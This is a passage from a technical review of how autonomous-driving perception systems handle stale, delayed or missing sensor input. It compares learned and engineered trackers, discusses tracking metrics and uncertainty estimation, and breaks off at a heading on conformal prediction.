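In *Timealign*, Song, Peng and colleagues (2024) simulated a stuck lidar by giving GraphBEV, a fusion detector designed to tolerate slightly misplaced sensors, the previous scan instead of the current one. Its average precision fell from 0.823 to 0.595 for cars and from 0.980 to 0.306 for buses. GraphBEV can correct for a misplaced sensor, which shifts every object in the same way, but a delay shifts each object according to its own motion.

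Song and colleagues' remedy uses a recurrent network to predict the current lidar features from the three preceding scans. Another layer then combines this prediction with the scan that arrived, using the camera features as a guide to the current scene. They took the idea from the Kalman filter. During training, they inserted stuck scans at random so that the network could learn when to rely on its prediction.

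With a stuck scan, average precision for cars rose from 0.595 to 0.656, recovering about a quarter of the loss, and for buses it rose to 0.769. But with fresh lidar, the score for cars fell from 0.823 to 0.789, so average accuracy for cars would improve overall only if more than a third of all scans were stuck. These figures are rough, especially for buses, because the test used a very small part of nuScenes.

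### Scoring an output when it arrives

Ordinary benchmarks compare a detector's output with the labels for the image it processed, however long the processing took. Streaming evaluation accounts for this delay by comparing the output with the world at the time the vehicle would use it.

If a detector starts on an image at time t and needs τ seconds, its result arrives at t + τ and remains the newest available until t + 2τ. If τ is 0.5 seconds, every result is between 0.5 and 1 second old while in use, and a car crossing at 15 metres per second has moved between 7.5 and 15 metres since the image was taken. All the sensors are working in this example, and the output is stale only because the network is slow.

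Peng and colleagues applied streaming evaluation to camera-based 3D detection, using a version of nuScenes with twelve labelled frames per second instead of two. BEVFormer scored 0.310 mAP on a fast graphics card, where it processed 2.4 images per second. On an old card it processed 0.3 images per second, so its results were three to seven seconds old, and it scored 0.074 mAP.

They also compared ways of compensating for the delay on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for vehicles and robots, where their own detector processes about 1.8 images per second.

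| What happens between results | mAP |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last boxes | 0.304 |
| Train the network to predict one fixed moment ahead | 0.314 |
| Move each box at its estimated velocity | 0.331 |
| Speed up the network to 3.4 images per second | 0.334 |
| Predict each object's path and read off the position | 0.353 |

Moving the boxes at constant velocity, as a coasting Kalman filter does, gives more than half the improvement of learned path prediction and works about as well as nearly doubling the network's speed. The remaining improvement comes from a network that can predict turns and changes of speed.

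The average position error, like the box errors in NDS, covers only boxes that still match an object, so it leaves out any box that has fallen too far behind. The average is 0.680 metres when the system repeats its last boxes and 0.683 metres when it moves them, but these similar figures don't show that the delay hardly affected position.

### A tracker that misses its deadline

Chen measured the same effect in video segmentation of one object at a time. At 30 frames per second, a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds. If the tracker doesn't have a new mask ready in time, the test uses the last mask the tracker finished. DAM4SAM, an accurate tracker based on SAM 2, needs about 38 milliseconds per frame on high-definition video.

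The tracker loses much more than the roughly one frame in eight that might be expected, because every mask finishes after its deadline and the mask in use nearly always belongs to an earlier frame. Chen scored the masks with J&F, the average of how well the masked areas overlap and how well their outlines agree. DAM4SAM's mean over four test sets fell from 0.733 without a time limit to 0.546 with one. It fell furthest on long videos, from 0.838 to 0.527. StreamDAM, Chen's rebuilt version, scored 0.727 under the time limit.

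That recovery came almost entirely from speed. Chen changed how the code runs on the graphics processor, which brought nearly all frames under 33 milliseconds without altering the masks. The learned estimate of whether the object is present addresses a different fault, in which the tracker keeps marking an object that has left, and it did little for the average score. Without a time limit, StreamDAM scored 0.730, slightly below the original. It did better on a set of difficult videos (0.627 against 0.610) and worse on videos of objects that change shape (0.547 against 0.570).

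The learned estimate is nevertheless better at recognising when an object is absent. Its false-present rate was 8.0% at one choice of threshold, compared with 23.4% for the original tracker's score. A stricter threshold alone lowers that rate, but it also makes the tracker call more visible objects absent. A fairer comparison holds the false-present rate equal, and the learned estimate then reduced the false-absent rate from 9.9% to 6.7%.

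Chen also found self-sustaining judgements of absence in the original tracker that lasted up to 235 frames, or nearly eight seconds at 30 frames per second. This is the closest these studies come to measuring how long a stale interpretation lasts, but Chen gives no such duration for outdated judgements of presence.

### Memory when the cameras go dark

A memory of past camera input helps with some camera failures and hurts with others. In *ReSMap*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a network that maps lane dividers, road edges and crossings from six cameras and a stored satellite image. They trained one version with a short memory of bird's-eye-view features from the cameras and one without, then tested both with camera images replaced by black ones. The comparison also includes MapTracker, an earlier network that has a memory but no satellite image. The scores are mean average precision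 (mAP).

| Black cameras | ReSMap with memory | ReSMap without memory | MapTracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 47.3 | 40.3 |
| Front | 50.3 | 44.2 | 23.0 |
| Three at the front | 45.1 | 42.6 | 10.8 |
| All six | 32.9 | 40.1 | 0.1 |

The version with memory scores higher than the one without until the last camera fails, and then it scores much lower. Kim and colleagues attribute this to corrupted camera features that enter the memory and spread from frame to frame. The satellite side of the network has no memory, so the corrupted history affects only the camera side. Their explanation fits the table, but a score averaged over frames cannot show whether the error grows with time.

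The cameras seem to be black for the whole test, which would leave MapTracker's memory without a single good frame. Its result of 0.1 therefore probably doesn't show that the memory loses the road as soon as the cameras fail. A blackout after several seconds of clear images would be a more interesting test for a vehicle. A mapping model should pass that test more easily than a detector, since lane markings don't move.

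*A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection* (2024) found that memory helped under a milder fault. It compared a small BEVFormer with and without its history on images altered in ways chosen to do the most harm, and the version with history lost notably less accuracy. The altered images still show the cars, so a memory can average out errors that differ between frames, which it can't do with black images. The method may also have favoured the version with history, because it searched for harmful alterations only at the first and twenty-first frames of each scene and reused them on the frames between. The alterations may therefore have suited those two frames best.

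Both tests apply the fault from the first frame, so neither shows how long useful history survives after good input stops.

### Faults while the vehicle is driving

Blank camera images also degrade planning. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) describes BridgeAD, an end-to-end driving network that reuses its own earlier predictions and plans. With all six cameras working, its planned path on nuScenes was on average 0.59 metres from the human driver's, and 0.09% of its plans led to a collision. With blank images, these figures rose to 2.76 metres and 1.83%. With only the front camera working, they were 0.68 metres and 0.22%, so the network hardly needed the other five cameras for these recordings.

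These are open-loop results. The recorded vehicle follows the human driver's path whatever the network plans, so a bad plan never leads to a worse situation. In a closed-loop test the network's commands move the vehicle, and errors can build up. Results from the two kinds of test can disagree even with clean input. In the same paper's simulator comparison, a planner called TCP-traj had more than twice BridgeAD's open-loop error, 1.70 metres against 0.71, but completed 30% of its routes against BridgeAD's 23%. (TCP-traj had help in training from an expert system.)

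*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports closed-loop tests with degraded camera and lidar data, in which the loss of detection accuracy was a poor guide to how the vehicle would drive. Lidar faults caused collisions even where the detector's accuracy had fallen only slightly. During these runs, vehicles briefly disappeared from the detector's output and reappeared a few frames later, which probably made the planner's input unstable. Camera faults had more varied effects, including unsteady steering on runs that the vehicle completed.

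In a closed-loop simulation, Shahriar and colleagues fed Autoware old lidar scans with new timestamps, mixed in with genuine scans. In one run the car braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. In another it failed to register an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. The tracker sometimes gave the current and outdated copies of one object separate identities and tracked both at once. These runs show that stale input can affect braking, but they are single demonstrations and don't establish how often this happens. Autoware also combines learned detectors with an engineered tracker, and we can't tell from the outcome which of the two kept the old vehicle.

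A limited literature search found no closed-loop test of an end-to-end driving network with frozen or lost camera frames.

### Answers from a black image

Some developers use vision-language models to explain or choose driving actions. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tests twelve of them with a benchmark called DriveBench. The benchmark contains about 20,500 questions on driving scenes and includes clean images, images with fifteen kinds of corruption, and completely black images. One type of question asks how a given road user is moving and offers three answers, so random guessing would be right about 33% of the time. People who saw the clean images answered 93.3% correctly.

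| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

Three of these models do about as well with no picture as with one. The wording of the questions helps them, because it names the camera and the object's position in the image. A car in the middle of the front camera's view is usually going straight ahead, so a model can guess that without the image. The other three lose much of their accuracy, and two of them fall below chance. Some of the answers counted as wrong may have been refusals, which would be the right response to a black image.

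The models were better at noticing the damage when the question mentioned it. Xie and colleagues found that models then more often replied that they could not tell. Such replies lower a model's score on the benchmark, although a driver would prefer them to a confident guess. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 points when the question said that a camera had crashed, and by 11 when it mentioned lost frames.

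All of this is guessing from prior knowledge, which is a different fault from keeping a stale interpretation. Xie and colleagues removed questions that depended heavily on earlier frames and gave each model input from a single moment, so it had no earlier interpretation to keep. To separate the two faults, researchers could show a model two clips that end in the same black frames, one of a car indicating and slowing down and one of a car driving steadily. A model that guesses from prior knowledge would give the same answer after both clips, while one that carries its interpretation forward would give different answers. Carrying it forward would be right for a moment, but the interpretation becomes stale if the model is still equally confident in it five seconds later.

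The models in the table are now old. Newer benchmarks have extended the method but don't address this question. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes USB, a benchmark that applies twenty disturbances to less orderly driving scenes and grades both the reasoning and the decision. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a model has enough evidence to answer.

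### How long a stale track lasts

Nobody appears to have measured how long a learned tracker keeps a vanished object when its input fails, although the literature search on this point was narrow and may have missed such a study. The track lifetimes given in papers are settings rather than measurements. For example, *MUTR3D* (2022) describes a multi-camera track-query network that removes a query after its score stays below 0.35 for five consecutive frames, which is 2.5 seconds on labelled nuScenes frames.

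This setting doesn't limit how long a stale track can last, because a single score above 0.35 restarts the count. A frozen image of the car could keep restarting it. Only a test can show how soon the score falls when the image goes black. *Learnable Online Graph Representations for 3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2021) notes the usual trade-off in keeping unobserved tracks longer, but only for working sensors, and it gives no duration.

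The missing experiment could use existing recordings of cars turning off or driving out of range, which are common in ordinary traffic. Researchers would run the tracker on good input until it had an established track, then start the fault just before the car left. Labels from the intact recording would show where the car went. The stale lifetime would be the time from when the car was more than, say, two metres from its track until the tracker stopped reporting that track. The experiment would need labels at twelve frames per second, because labels at two per second are too far apart to measure lifetimes shorter than half a second.

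Each departure would be replayed four times, with a black image, a frozen image, a constant delay and no fault. The no-fault replay is needed because a tracker with working sensors also keeps tracks for a while. The result should be a curve showing the share of stale tracks that remain after each tenth of a second, because an average lifetime would be misleading when some tracks outlast the recording. With 100 departures per condition, a share of 50% would have a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a tracker that drops stale tracks after one second from one that keeps them for as long as the freeze lasts.

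A tracker that deleted every track at the first black frame would score perfectly on this measure, so the experiment also needs matching runs in which the car stays on the road, and a count of how many of those cars the tracker drops.

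## Learned and engineered trackers compared on the same data

Until someone runs that experiment, the closest evidence comes from studies that run a learned tracker and an engineered filter on the same recordings. Most of these studies use good input and measure each estimate's error. Their results are still relevant to stale tracks, because a coasting track depends on the last speed estimate before the detections stopped.

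### KalmanNet on car radar

In *Performance Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based State Estimation* (2024), Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz compared KalmanNet, which uses a network to compute the Kalman gain, with an IMM, which runs several motion models at once. They trained KalmanNet on about 5,000 sequences from RadarScenes, a public set of radar recordings, then tested both filters on two other drives recorded with the same radars and an accurate reference system. In one drive, the tracked car drove a figure of eight, a common stress test for trackers, and in the other, the test vehicle followed a car along a road. Labels identified the radar points that belonged to the car, so the comparison covers state estimation but not matching radar points to tracks or deleting tracks.

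| Root-mean-square error | KalmanNet | IMM |
|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight, position | 1.23 m | 1.08 m |
| Figure of eight, velocity | 2.98 m/s | 1.28 m/s |
| Following, position | 0.92 m | 0.90 m |
| Following, velocity | 1.59 m/s | 0.45 m/s |

KalmanNet and the IMM locate the car about equally well, but KalmanNet's velocity error is two to three and a half times as large. This does little harm to the position estimate while detections keep arriving, but it matters much more in a gap. On the follow drive, the velocity error alone would put a coasting track off by 1.6 metres after one second with KalmanNet and 0.45 metres with the IMM. KalmanNet also extrapolates acceleration, and its average acceleration error on that drive was 5 to 8 metres per second squared along each axis, against about 0.5 for the IMM. A constant error of 5 would add 2.5 metres in the first second.

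Mehrfard and colleagues concluded that KalmanNet lacks the reliability and robustness that safety-critical systems need. They had not tuned the IMM, so its lead could have been larger. They also expected that more training data or a different training objective would improve KalmanNet only slightly.

That last prediction goes beyond the evidence. The training penalised only position errors, not velocity errors, and KalmanNet did worst on velocity. The test also covered only two drives, both of which differed from the training data. The IMM clearly did better in this test, but the study can't show whether KalmanNet's weakness comes from its design or its training.

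### AM-KNet

In 2026 Mehrfard and colleagues published a redesigned network, AM-KNet. It has separate modules for radar, lidar and camera measurements, so it can learn each sensor's typical errors. A second network adjusts the first according to the object's type and position and whether it is stationary, in the same lane or crossing. Training now penalises errors in every part of the state, including velocity.

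The new tests used nuScenes and View-of-Delft, a dataset recorded in Dutch city traffic. The engineered trackers were UKF-EOT, which contains several motion models, and OAFuser, which re-estimates its noise settings as it runs. The table gives mean absolute errors, with medians in brackets.

| Data and quantity | AM-KNet | UKF-EOT | OAFuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| View-of-Delft, forward position (m) | 0.27 (0.11) | 0.74 (0.13) | 1.20 (0.26) |
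| View-of-Delft, sideways velocity (m/s) | 0.57 (0.22) | 0.34 (0.16) | 1.20 (0.38) |
| nuScenes, forward position (m) | 2.13 (0.26) | 4.35 (0.26) | 6.38 (0.38) |
| nuScenes, forward velocity (m/s) | 0.91 (0.26) | 2.07 (0.37) | 2.87 (0.62) |

On nuScenes, AM-KNet and UKF-EOT have the same median position error, but UKF-EOT's mean error is twice as high. The difference must come from a minority of very large errors, which AM-KNet makes less often or less severely. That is an advantage for safety if it holds up. However, a poor starting estimate or unsuitable noise settings can also cause such errors, and Mehrfard and colleagues did not tune either competitor intensively.

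AM-KNet only partly resolves the objection from 2024. It shows that a learned filter can be more accurate than some engineered ones on real traffic data. But the earlier test used unfamiliar drives, whereas AM-KNet was trained on 60% of the nuScenes scenes in the study and tested on another 20%. The new comparison omits the IMM that beat KalmanNet, and the nuScenes test excludes radar because of its poor quality. The team also did not remove or degrade any measurements, so the filter's reliability when measurements are missing remains an open question. The paper's abstract claims only that AM-KNet narrows the gap with classical filters, which is more cautious than the results in its tables.

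It is also hard to tell how much the redesign helped. A row labelled "KNet Base" scores almost as well as the full system, with a forward position error of 0.29 metres on View-of-Delft. The text attributes some of that row's figures to AM-KNet, so the row probably describes the new network without the second, adjusting network, rather than the original KalmanNet.

### What tracking scores count

Comparisons of complete trackers, which also match detections and delete tracks, usually report one or more of three scores:

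MOTA = 1 − (missed boxes + false boxes + identity switches) / labelled boxes

IDF1 = 2 × IDTP / (2 × IDTP + IDFP + IDFN)

HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

MOTA mostly reflects detection, since an identity switch counts no more than one missed box. IDF1 pairs each labelled object with a single track for the whole recording, then counts the boxes that fit this pairing (IDTP), the leftover track boxes (IDFP) and the leftover labels (IDFN). HOTA gives equal weight to detection (DetA) and identity (AssA). DetA is the number of correct boxes divided by all correct, missed and false boxes, and AssA measures how consistently each track stays with one object. HOTA averages its results over several levels of required overlap.

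If a tracker locates a car perfectly in each of 100 frames but gives it a new identity halfway through, it scores 99% on MOTA, 50% on IDF1 and 71% on HOTA.

None of the three scores includes speed, so KalmanNet's largest weakness would not appear in any of them. The scores also depend on which boxes the tracker reports. In the next example, a tracker follows a car perfectly for 90 frames, stops receiving detections, and coasts the track for 10 more frames.

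| The car in the last 10 frames | Coasted box reported? | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gone | Yes | 88.9% | 94.7% | 90.0% |
| Gone | No | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Still there and labelled | Yes, in the right place | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Still there and labelled | No | 90.0% | 94.7% | 90.0% |

In the second row, the tracker has kept a stale track for a full second and still has a perfect score. The score is fair if the planner receives only the reported boxes. But an engineer may reasonably also pass the unreported tracks to the planner, to keep the vehicle cautious near a car hidden by spray. The vehicle might then brake for a car that has gone, and the tracker's score would still be 100%. An unreported track can also do harm later by matching a different car's detection and giving that car the old identity and speed.

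Conversely, a correct box around a hidden car counts as a false positive if the car has no label. Developers who tune a tracker for these scores therefore have a reason to stop reporting coasted boxes, even if the planner needs them.

### Recurrent networks inside an engineered tracker

In *Towards Data-driven Multi-target Tracking for Autonomous Driving*, Fruhwirth-Reisinger, Krispel and colleagues (2020) built an IMM tracker with three motion models and replaced two of its parts with recurrent networks, separately and together. One network predicts where each object will be next, and the other matches detections to tracks. They tested every version on ten KITTI recordings with all types of road user, first using all detections and then with the detections from some frames removed. The table gives MOTA in per cent and includes a 3D version of SORT, which has a single motion model.

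| Tracker | All detections | Every second frame removed | Two of every three frames removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D SORT | 76.5 | 63.1 | 55.7 |
| IMM | 75.9 | 71.6 | 63.0 |
| IMM, learned prediction | 77.2 | 72.0 | 63.8 |
| IMM, learned matching | 76.2 | 72.1 | 67.2 |
| Both parts learned | 75.6 | 71.7 | 67.3 |

The learned parts make little difference until two frames in three are missing, and then nearly all of the gain comes from learned matching. Learned prediction adds less than a point and makes the boxes less accurate. When it replaced the three motion models, a score for how well the boxes fit the labels fell from 71.5% to 61.1%. Learned matching produced more identity switches than the IMM in that test, 44 against 28.

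The learned matching did not transfer well to other data. On KITTI's standard tracking recordings, with no detections removed, it scored 64.5% against the IMM's 68.9%. When the researchers switched to a detector they had not used to train the network, the gap widened from 4.4 points to 8.3.

These gaps are much easier to handle than a sensor failure because they last at most 0.2 seconds and come at regular intervals. The researchers also extended each tracker's deletion limit by the length of the gap. The results show that a network can match detections well when they arrive less often, but not how the tracker would respond if detections stopped without warning.

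### Transformers and random-finite-set filters

A random-finite-set filter treats the objects in a scene as a set of unknown size and estimates their number and positions together. One common type, the probability hypothesis density (PHD) filter, computes a density over the ground whose integral over an area is the expected number of objects there.

*ModTrack* (Iyer, Roberts and Ayanian, 2026) compares a tracker based on a PHD filter with published results from learned trackers, including SCFusion, which uses a transformer to combine camera views. The ModTrack tracker uses neural networks to detect people and describe their appearance, and explicit equations for every later step. Both datasets in the comparison show pedestrians filmed by fixed cameras. WildTrack has seven real cameras around a square, and MultiviewX has six simulated ones.

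| Tracker | WildTrack IDF1 | WildTrack MOTA | MultiviewX IDF1 | MultiviewX MOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTrajecter (learned) | 96.5 | 94.3 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| SCFusion (learned) | 95.9 | 92.4 | 85.0 | 92.5 |
| ModTrack | 95.5 | 91.4 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| MV-GLMB-OC (random finite set) | 74.3 | 69.7 | – | – |

On WildTrack, ModTrack scores within about a point of SCFusion but more than 20 points above the older filter, which is also a random-finite-set tracker. Whether a tracker is learned or engineered therefore predicts little about its score here. Part of ModTrack's lead over the older filter comes from additions that don't come from random-finite-set theory, such as fixed identity labels and appearance comparisons. Given the same detections, a standard PHD filter reached an IDF1 of 79.3 and switched identities 30 times, while ModTrack switched them twice.

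ModTrack's score also depends on its detector. When Iyer and colleagues replaced the detector's output with the labelled boxes, ModTrack's MOTA rose to 94.7 on WildTrack and 93.6 on MultiviewX. They conclude that the remaining gap to the learned trackers comes entirely from detection. That is plausible, but the learned trackers did not get the labelled boxes, so the comparison can't confirm it.

Small differences on WildTrack also mean little. The test set has 40 frames, covering 20 seconds, with about 20 people in each frame, so one point of MOTA is roughly eight errors. ModTrack's MOTA fell to 79.3 over all 400 frames, even though its detector had been trained on most of them.

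### Removing detections for one or two seconds

In *Towards Accurate State Estimation*, Nagy, Werghi and colleagues (2025) compared three engineered filters on longer gaps in detections. They used every object in the KITTI validation recordings that was visible for at least 35 frames before the gap and visible again after it. To create the gap, they removed the object's detections for 10 or 20 frames (one or two seconds).

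The baseline was a Kalman filter that assumes constant jerk, meaning that acceleration changes at a steady rate. The IMM combined constant-velocity, constant-acceleration and constant-jerk models. The team's own filter, MD-KF, uses the constant-jerk model but scales down its velocity, acceleration and jerk when recent detections give little sign of them. For example, the weight on velocity is

weight = min(1, scatter of recent positions / 0.14 m)

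If the detections of a parked car scatter by 3.5 centimetres, the weight is 0.25, so the filter keeps a quarter of the false speed at each prediction.

| Gap | Filter | HOTA | MOTA | Identity switches | Broken tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Constant jerk | 84.3 | 90.7 | 3 | 18 |
| | IMM | 84.8 | 91.3 | 2 | 11 |
| | MD-KF | 84.8 | 91.3 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 seconds | Constant jerk | 81.7 | 87.4 | 6 | 21 |
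| | IMM | 83.5 | 89.0 | 3 | 15 |
| | MD-KF | 83.8 | 89.5 | 3 | 14 |

After a one-second gap, the IMM and MD-KF recover tracks about equally well. After a two-second gap, MD-KF does slightly better than the IMM, and both do much better than the baseline. An engineered filter can therefore keep most established tracks through a two-second gap if its motion model is suitable. The share it recovers is less clear, because the results include counts of switches and breaks but not the number of interrupted objects.

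The baseline is weak for this purpose. A small error in jerk produces a position error that grows with the cube of time, so a filter that extrapolates jerk will drift in a long gap. Many trackers assume constant velocity for that reason. MD-KF's advantage may come largely from ignoring acceleration and jerk most of the time. Leaving aside detection noise, its published formula and settings would give a car braking at 6 metres per second squared an acceleration weight of about 0.1 at most. MD-KF would then coast the car from the earlier examples at nearly constant speed and make almost the same error as a simpler filter.

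Averaging over all frames and objects also dilutes the effect of the gaps on the scores. With the same detector and no detections removed, the IMM's MOTA was 91.1, slightly lower than with the one-second gaps. The tracker presumably reported its coasted boxes, since otherwise every removed detection would have counted as a miss.

The same team also ran the three filters on recordings from an automated vehicle in Munich and measured how far each prediction was from the next detection. The average distance over 56,997 predictions was 0.13 metres for all three, but for one car that reappeared from behind an obstruction, the distances were 0.55 metres with MD-KF, 0.84 with the IMM and 1.38 with the baseline. The researchers picked that case because it was difficult, so it doesn't show how often the filters differ this much. The average also excludes the time when an object is hidden, because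 there is then no detection to compare the prediction with.

Every object in the removal test comes back, so the test does not penalize a tracker that never deletes tracks. It measures recovery but not whether a tracker deletes the tracks of objects that have left.

### Removing cameras

Iyer and colleagues tested ModTrack on all 120 combinations of two or more of WildTrack's seven cameras. The table gives means and standard deviations across combinations.

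| Cameras | Combinations | IDF1 | MOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 95.5 | 91.4 |
| 6 | 7 | 91.7 ± 2.9 | 87.7 ± 2.0 |
| 5 | 21 | 85.1 ± 5.3 | 81.1 ± 4.7 |
| 4 | 35 | 74.5 ± 9.7 | 70.2 ± 9.0 |
| 3 | 35 | 57.8 ± 15.7 | 51.7 ± 16.2 |
| 2 | 21 | 31.6 ± 19.5 | 25.5 ± 18.3 |

ModTrack needs no retraining when a camera is missing, and losing one or two reduces its performance relatively little. When more are missing, its performance depends heavily on which cameras remain. Some of the loss occurs because, on pedestrian data, ModTrack by design discards any detection supported by only one camera, so a person clearly visible in only one camera's view gets no track. With two cameras left, it can track people only where the two views overlap.

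Each combination seems to stay the same throughout a run, so no camera fails or comes back while people are being tracked. The test therefore measures coverage, although the paper presents the results as evidence that the system copes with sudden sensor failure. ModTrack would have little time to recover a track anyway, because with its WildTrack settings it removes the track from the output at the first miss and deletes it about a second later.

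ModTrack also assumes a fixed detection probability of 0.9 on WildTrack. If that value stayed the same with two or three cameras, the filter treated too many misses as evidence that a person had left. Iyer and colleagues say the learned trackers would need extra engineering or retraining to run with fewer cameras. This is likely, but they did not test it.

### Never deleting a track, or deleting it quickly

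Work on two engineered trackers points to opposite answers on how long to keep a track. Immortal Tracker cut identity errors by never deleting a track. The RobMOT paper argues that a longer memory delays the removal of ghost tracks, which start from false detections and can make a vehicle avoid an object that isn't there.

The results are compatible because Immortal Tracker doesn't report its unmatched tracks. Like the track in the second row of the scoring example, they add no false boxes while they coast. Waymo's recordings also last only about 20 seconds, so no track was kept longer than that. On a long drive, old tracks would pile up and compete for new detections unless engineers limited their number or the distance at which they can match.

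RobMOT keeps or drops a track based on its history instead of giving every track the same lifetime. It accepts a detection with a low confidence score if it lies close to a confirmed track, but requires a higher score to start a new track. It then raises its confidence in the track when further detections arrive and lowers it when they don't. Nagy and colleagues report that this check raised MOTA by 29.5% and HOTA by 8.9% on KITTI with SECOND, one of the less accurate detectors they used. The much larger gain in MOTA is consistent with its formula, which subtracts every false box in full.

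RobMOT's gain supports deleting poorly supported tracks quickly, but it doesn't show how long to keep a well-supported one. A ghost track has a poor history because there was never an object behind it, whereas a stale track can have an excellent history. If the system tracks a car well for 30 seconds before it turns into a side street, a rule based on history keeps that car's track longest.

Designers must also choose what a tracker does when a lost object returns. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) describes the method used in the tracker OC-SORT. When a detection matches a lost track, OC-SORT draws a virtual path from the last detection to the new one and reruns the filter along it. This removes much of the error that built up during the gap. The method only works once the tracker has recognised the object again, so it doesn't help the planner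 while the object is hidden.

### Why the comparisons are seldom fair

The choice of detector often affects the score far more than the choice of filter. In the MD-KF study, changing the filter but not the detector moved HOTA by at most 0.35 points on unaltered KITTI data, while changing the detector and keeping MD-KF raised it from 77.7 to 86.3. If two papers use different detectors, a difference of a few points between their trackers is almost no evidence of how those trackers predict motion or delete tracks.

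Yang and colleagues list nine well-known trackers, all of which link detections from a separate detector. The nine use three different detectors and different thresholds for discarding overlapping boxes, from 0.3 to 0.8 where the survey gives a value. Seven of them process their tracks afterwards, mostly by interpolation, which fills a gap using detections from both before and after it. That is legitimate for analysing a recorded video, but a moving vehicle doesn't have the later detections, so these scores overstate how well the trackers would handle a gap on the road. Researchers also often split one video into training and test parts. The same people and places then appear in both, which favours any component that learned from the training part.

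The comparisons differ in how much the engineered filters were tuned. The Mercedes-Benz engineers left the filters largely untuned in both studies, while the networks learned from thousands of labelled sequences. A fairer comparison would use an automatic search to set the filter's noise values on the same training data. MD-KF's developers did tune their filter on KITTI's training recordings, although its score hardly changed when they varied the settings.

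Hardly any of this evidence involves degraded sensors. The Munich road test took place partly in rain, but the results don't separate wet conditions from dry. In the other studies, researchers deleted whole detections or cameras and left the rest of the data unchanged, but fog and dirt also make the remaining detections less accurate and add false ones.

The removal test is also hard to extend to the learned trackers that matter most here. A Kalman filter takes a list of detections, so researchers can delete one car from the list and leave everything else unchanged. A track-query network takes the image itself as input, so there is no such list to edit. To hide a car, researchers would have to paint over it in every camera image and remove its lidar points, and the network might react to the painted patch. For a fair comparison, the engineered tracker would have to use detections from the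 same altered images, including any false detections that the patches cause.

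## Whether stated uncertainty rises as the input gets worse

A Kalman filter gives detections made in fog less weight only if its measurement variance R goes up, and most trackers keep R fixed. A learned detector could instead output a variance with each box and raise it in fog, because the fog is visible in its input. Whether the variance rises by the right amount depends on how the detector was trained.

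### Noisy input and unfamiliar input

A detector's aleatoric uncertainty about an object's position comes from noise in its input, and more training data would not remove it. For example, a car 80 metres away returns few lidar points, and several boxes fit them about equally well. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the network's limited training. A network that has never seen snow may place boxes badly even where the input is good enough to place them well, and training on snowy scenes could fix that. Fog causes both kinds of uncertainty because it weakens the signal and produces patterns that are missing from clear-weather recordings.

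The variances from a detector that processes one frame at a time can't be used to detect stale input such as a frozen image. The frozen image is as sharp and familiar as when the camera took it, so the detector keeps outputting the same boxes with the same variances while the true error grows every second.

### Training a detector to output a variance

For each coordinate, the network outputs a position x̂ and a variance σ². Training then minimises the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which has the same two parts as the loss for Recursive KalmanNet:

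loss = (x − x̂)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

where x is the labelled position. The loss for a single error is again lowest when σ² equals the error squared. The network can't know the error in advance, so its best output is the mean squared error for inputs that look alike. If half the boxes around distant cars are 0.2 metres off and the other half 0.6 metres off, the best variance is 0.2 m², a standard deviation of 0.45 metres.

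This works for the kinds of noise in the training recordings. For an input unlike any in those recordings, the network has to extrapolate both the position and the variance, and nothing in the loss makes it predict a higher variance.

The variance outputs also affect accuracy. In *Taming Perception Jitter*, Schröder, Marcinkus and Lienkamp (2026) added them to the lidar detector CenterPoint. mAP fell from 59.1 to 55.6 on nuScenes but rose from 37.5 to 47.8 on their own dataset, which covers only 16 minutes of driving. They suggest that the training loss helps when data are scarce because it gives noisy examples less weight.

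Some trackers obtain R in other ways. In *Deep Radar Sensor Models for Accurate and Robust Object Tracking*, Ebert, Gumpp and colleagues trained a network to correct the tracked position of a car from radar data, then measured its errors in cells of 10 metres by 10 degrees. Their tracker looks up R by distance and angle, so it uses the same value in rain and in sunshine. ModTrack, by Iyer and colleagues, calculates R from the sensor's geometry. For example, a one-degree error is 0.5 metres sideways at a distance of 30 metres and 1 metre at 60. One part of the calculation responds to the current image, increasing the variance when a learned depth network gives a confident estimate that differs from the geometric one.

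### Several networks, or one network run several times

An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately, usually from different random starting values. On familiar input the networks tend to agree, and on unfamiliar input they should disagree, which gives a measure of epistemic uncertainty:

total variance = average of the stated variances + variance of the predicted positions

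If three networks place a car at 29, 30 and 31 metres, each with a variance of 0.25 m², the total variance is 0.25 + 0.67 = 0.92 m², where 0.67 is the variance of the three positions. Dropout sampling gets a similar spread from one network by running it several times with a random part switched off each time. Both methods multiply the computing time, and Schröder and colleagues note that they are usually too slow for a moving vehicle. The networks in an ensemble can also all give the same wrong answer, because they learned from the same recordings.

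In 3D detection, both methods have a more basic problem, because software has to work out which boxes from the different networks or runs belong to the same object. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov et al., 2026) compared six networks and six runs with a learned variance on clean nuScenes data, using a camera detector and a lidar detector. In crowded scenes, the matching often merged neighbouring traffic cones and barriers. The resulting variances were mostly far too small, and the camera detector's mAP fell from 38.3 to 33.2 with the ensemble. Doubling the number of runs didn't help. The paper's tables cover these two methods only on clean data, so they don't show whether disagreement grows as sensor input degrades.

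### What conformal prediction guarantees

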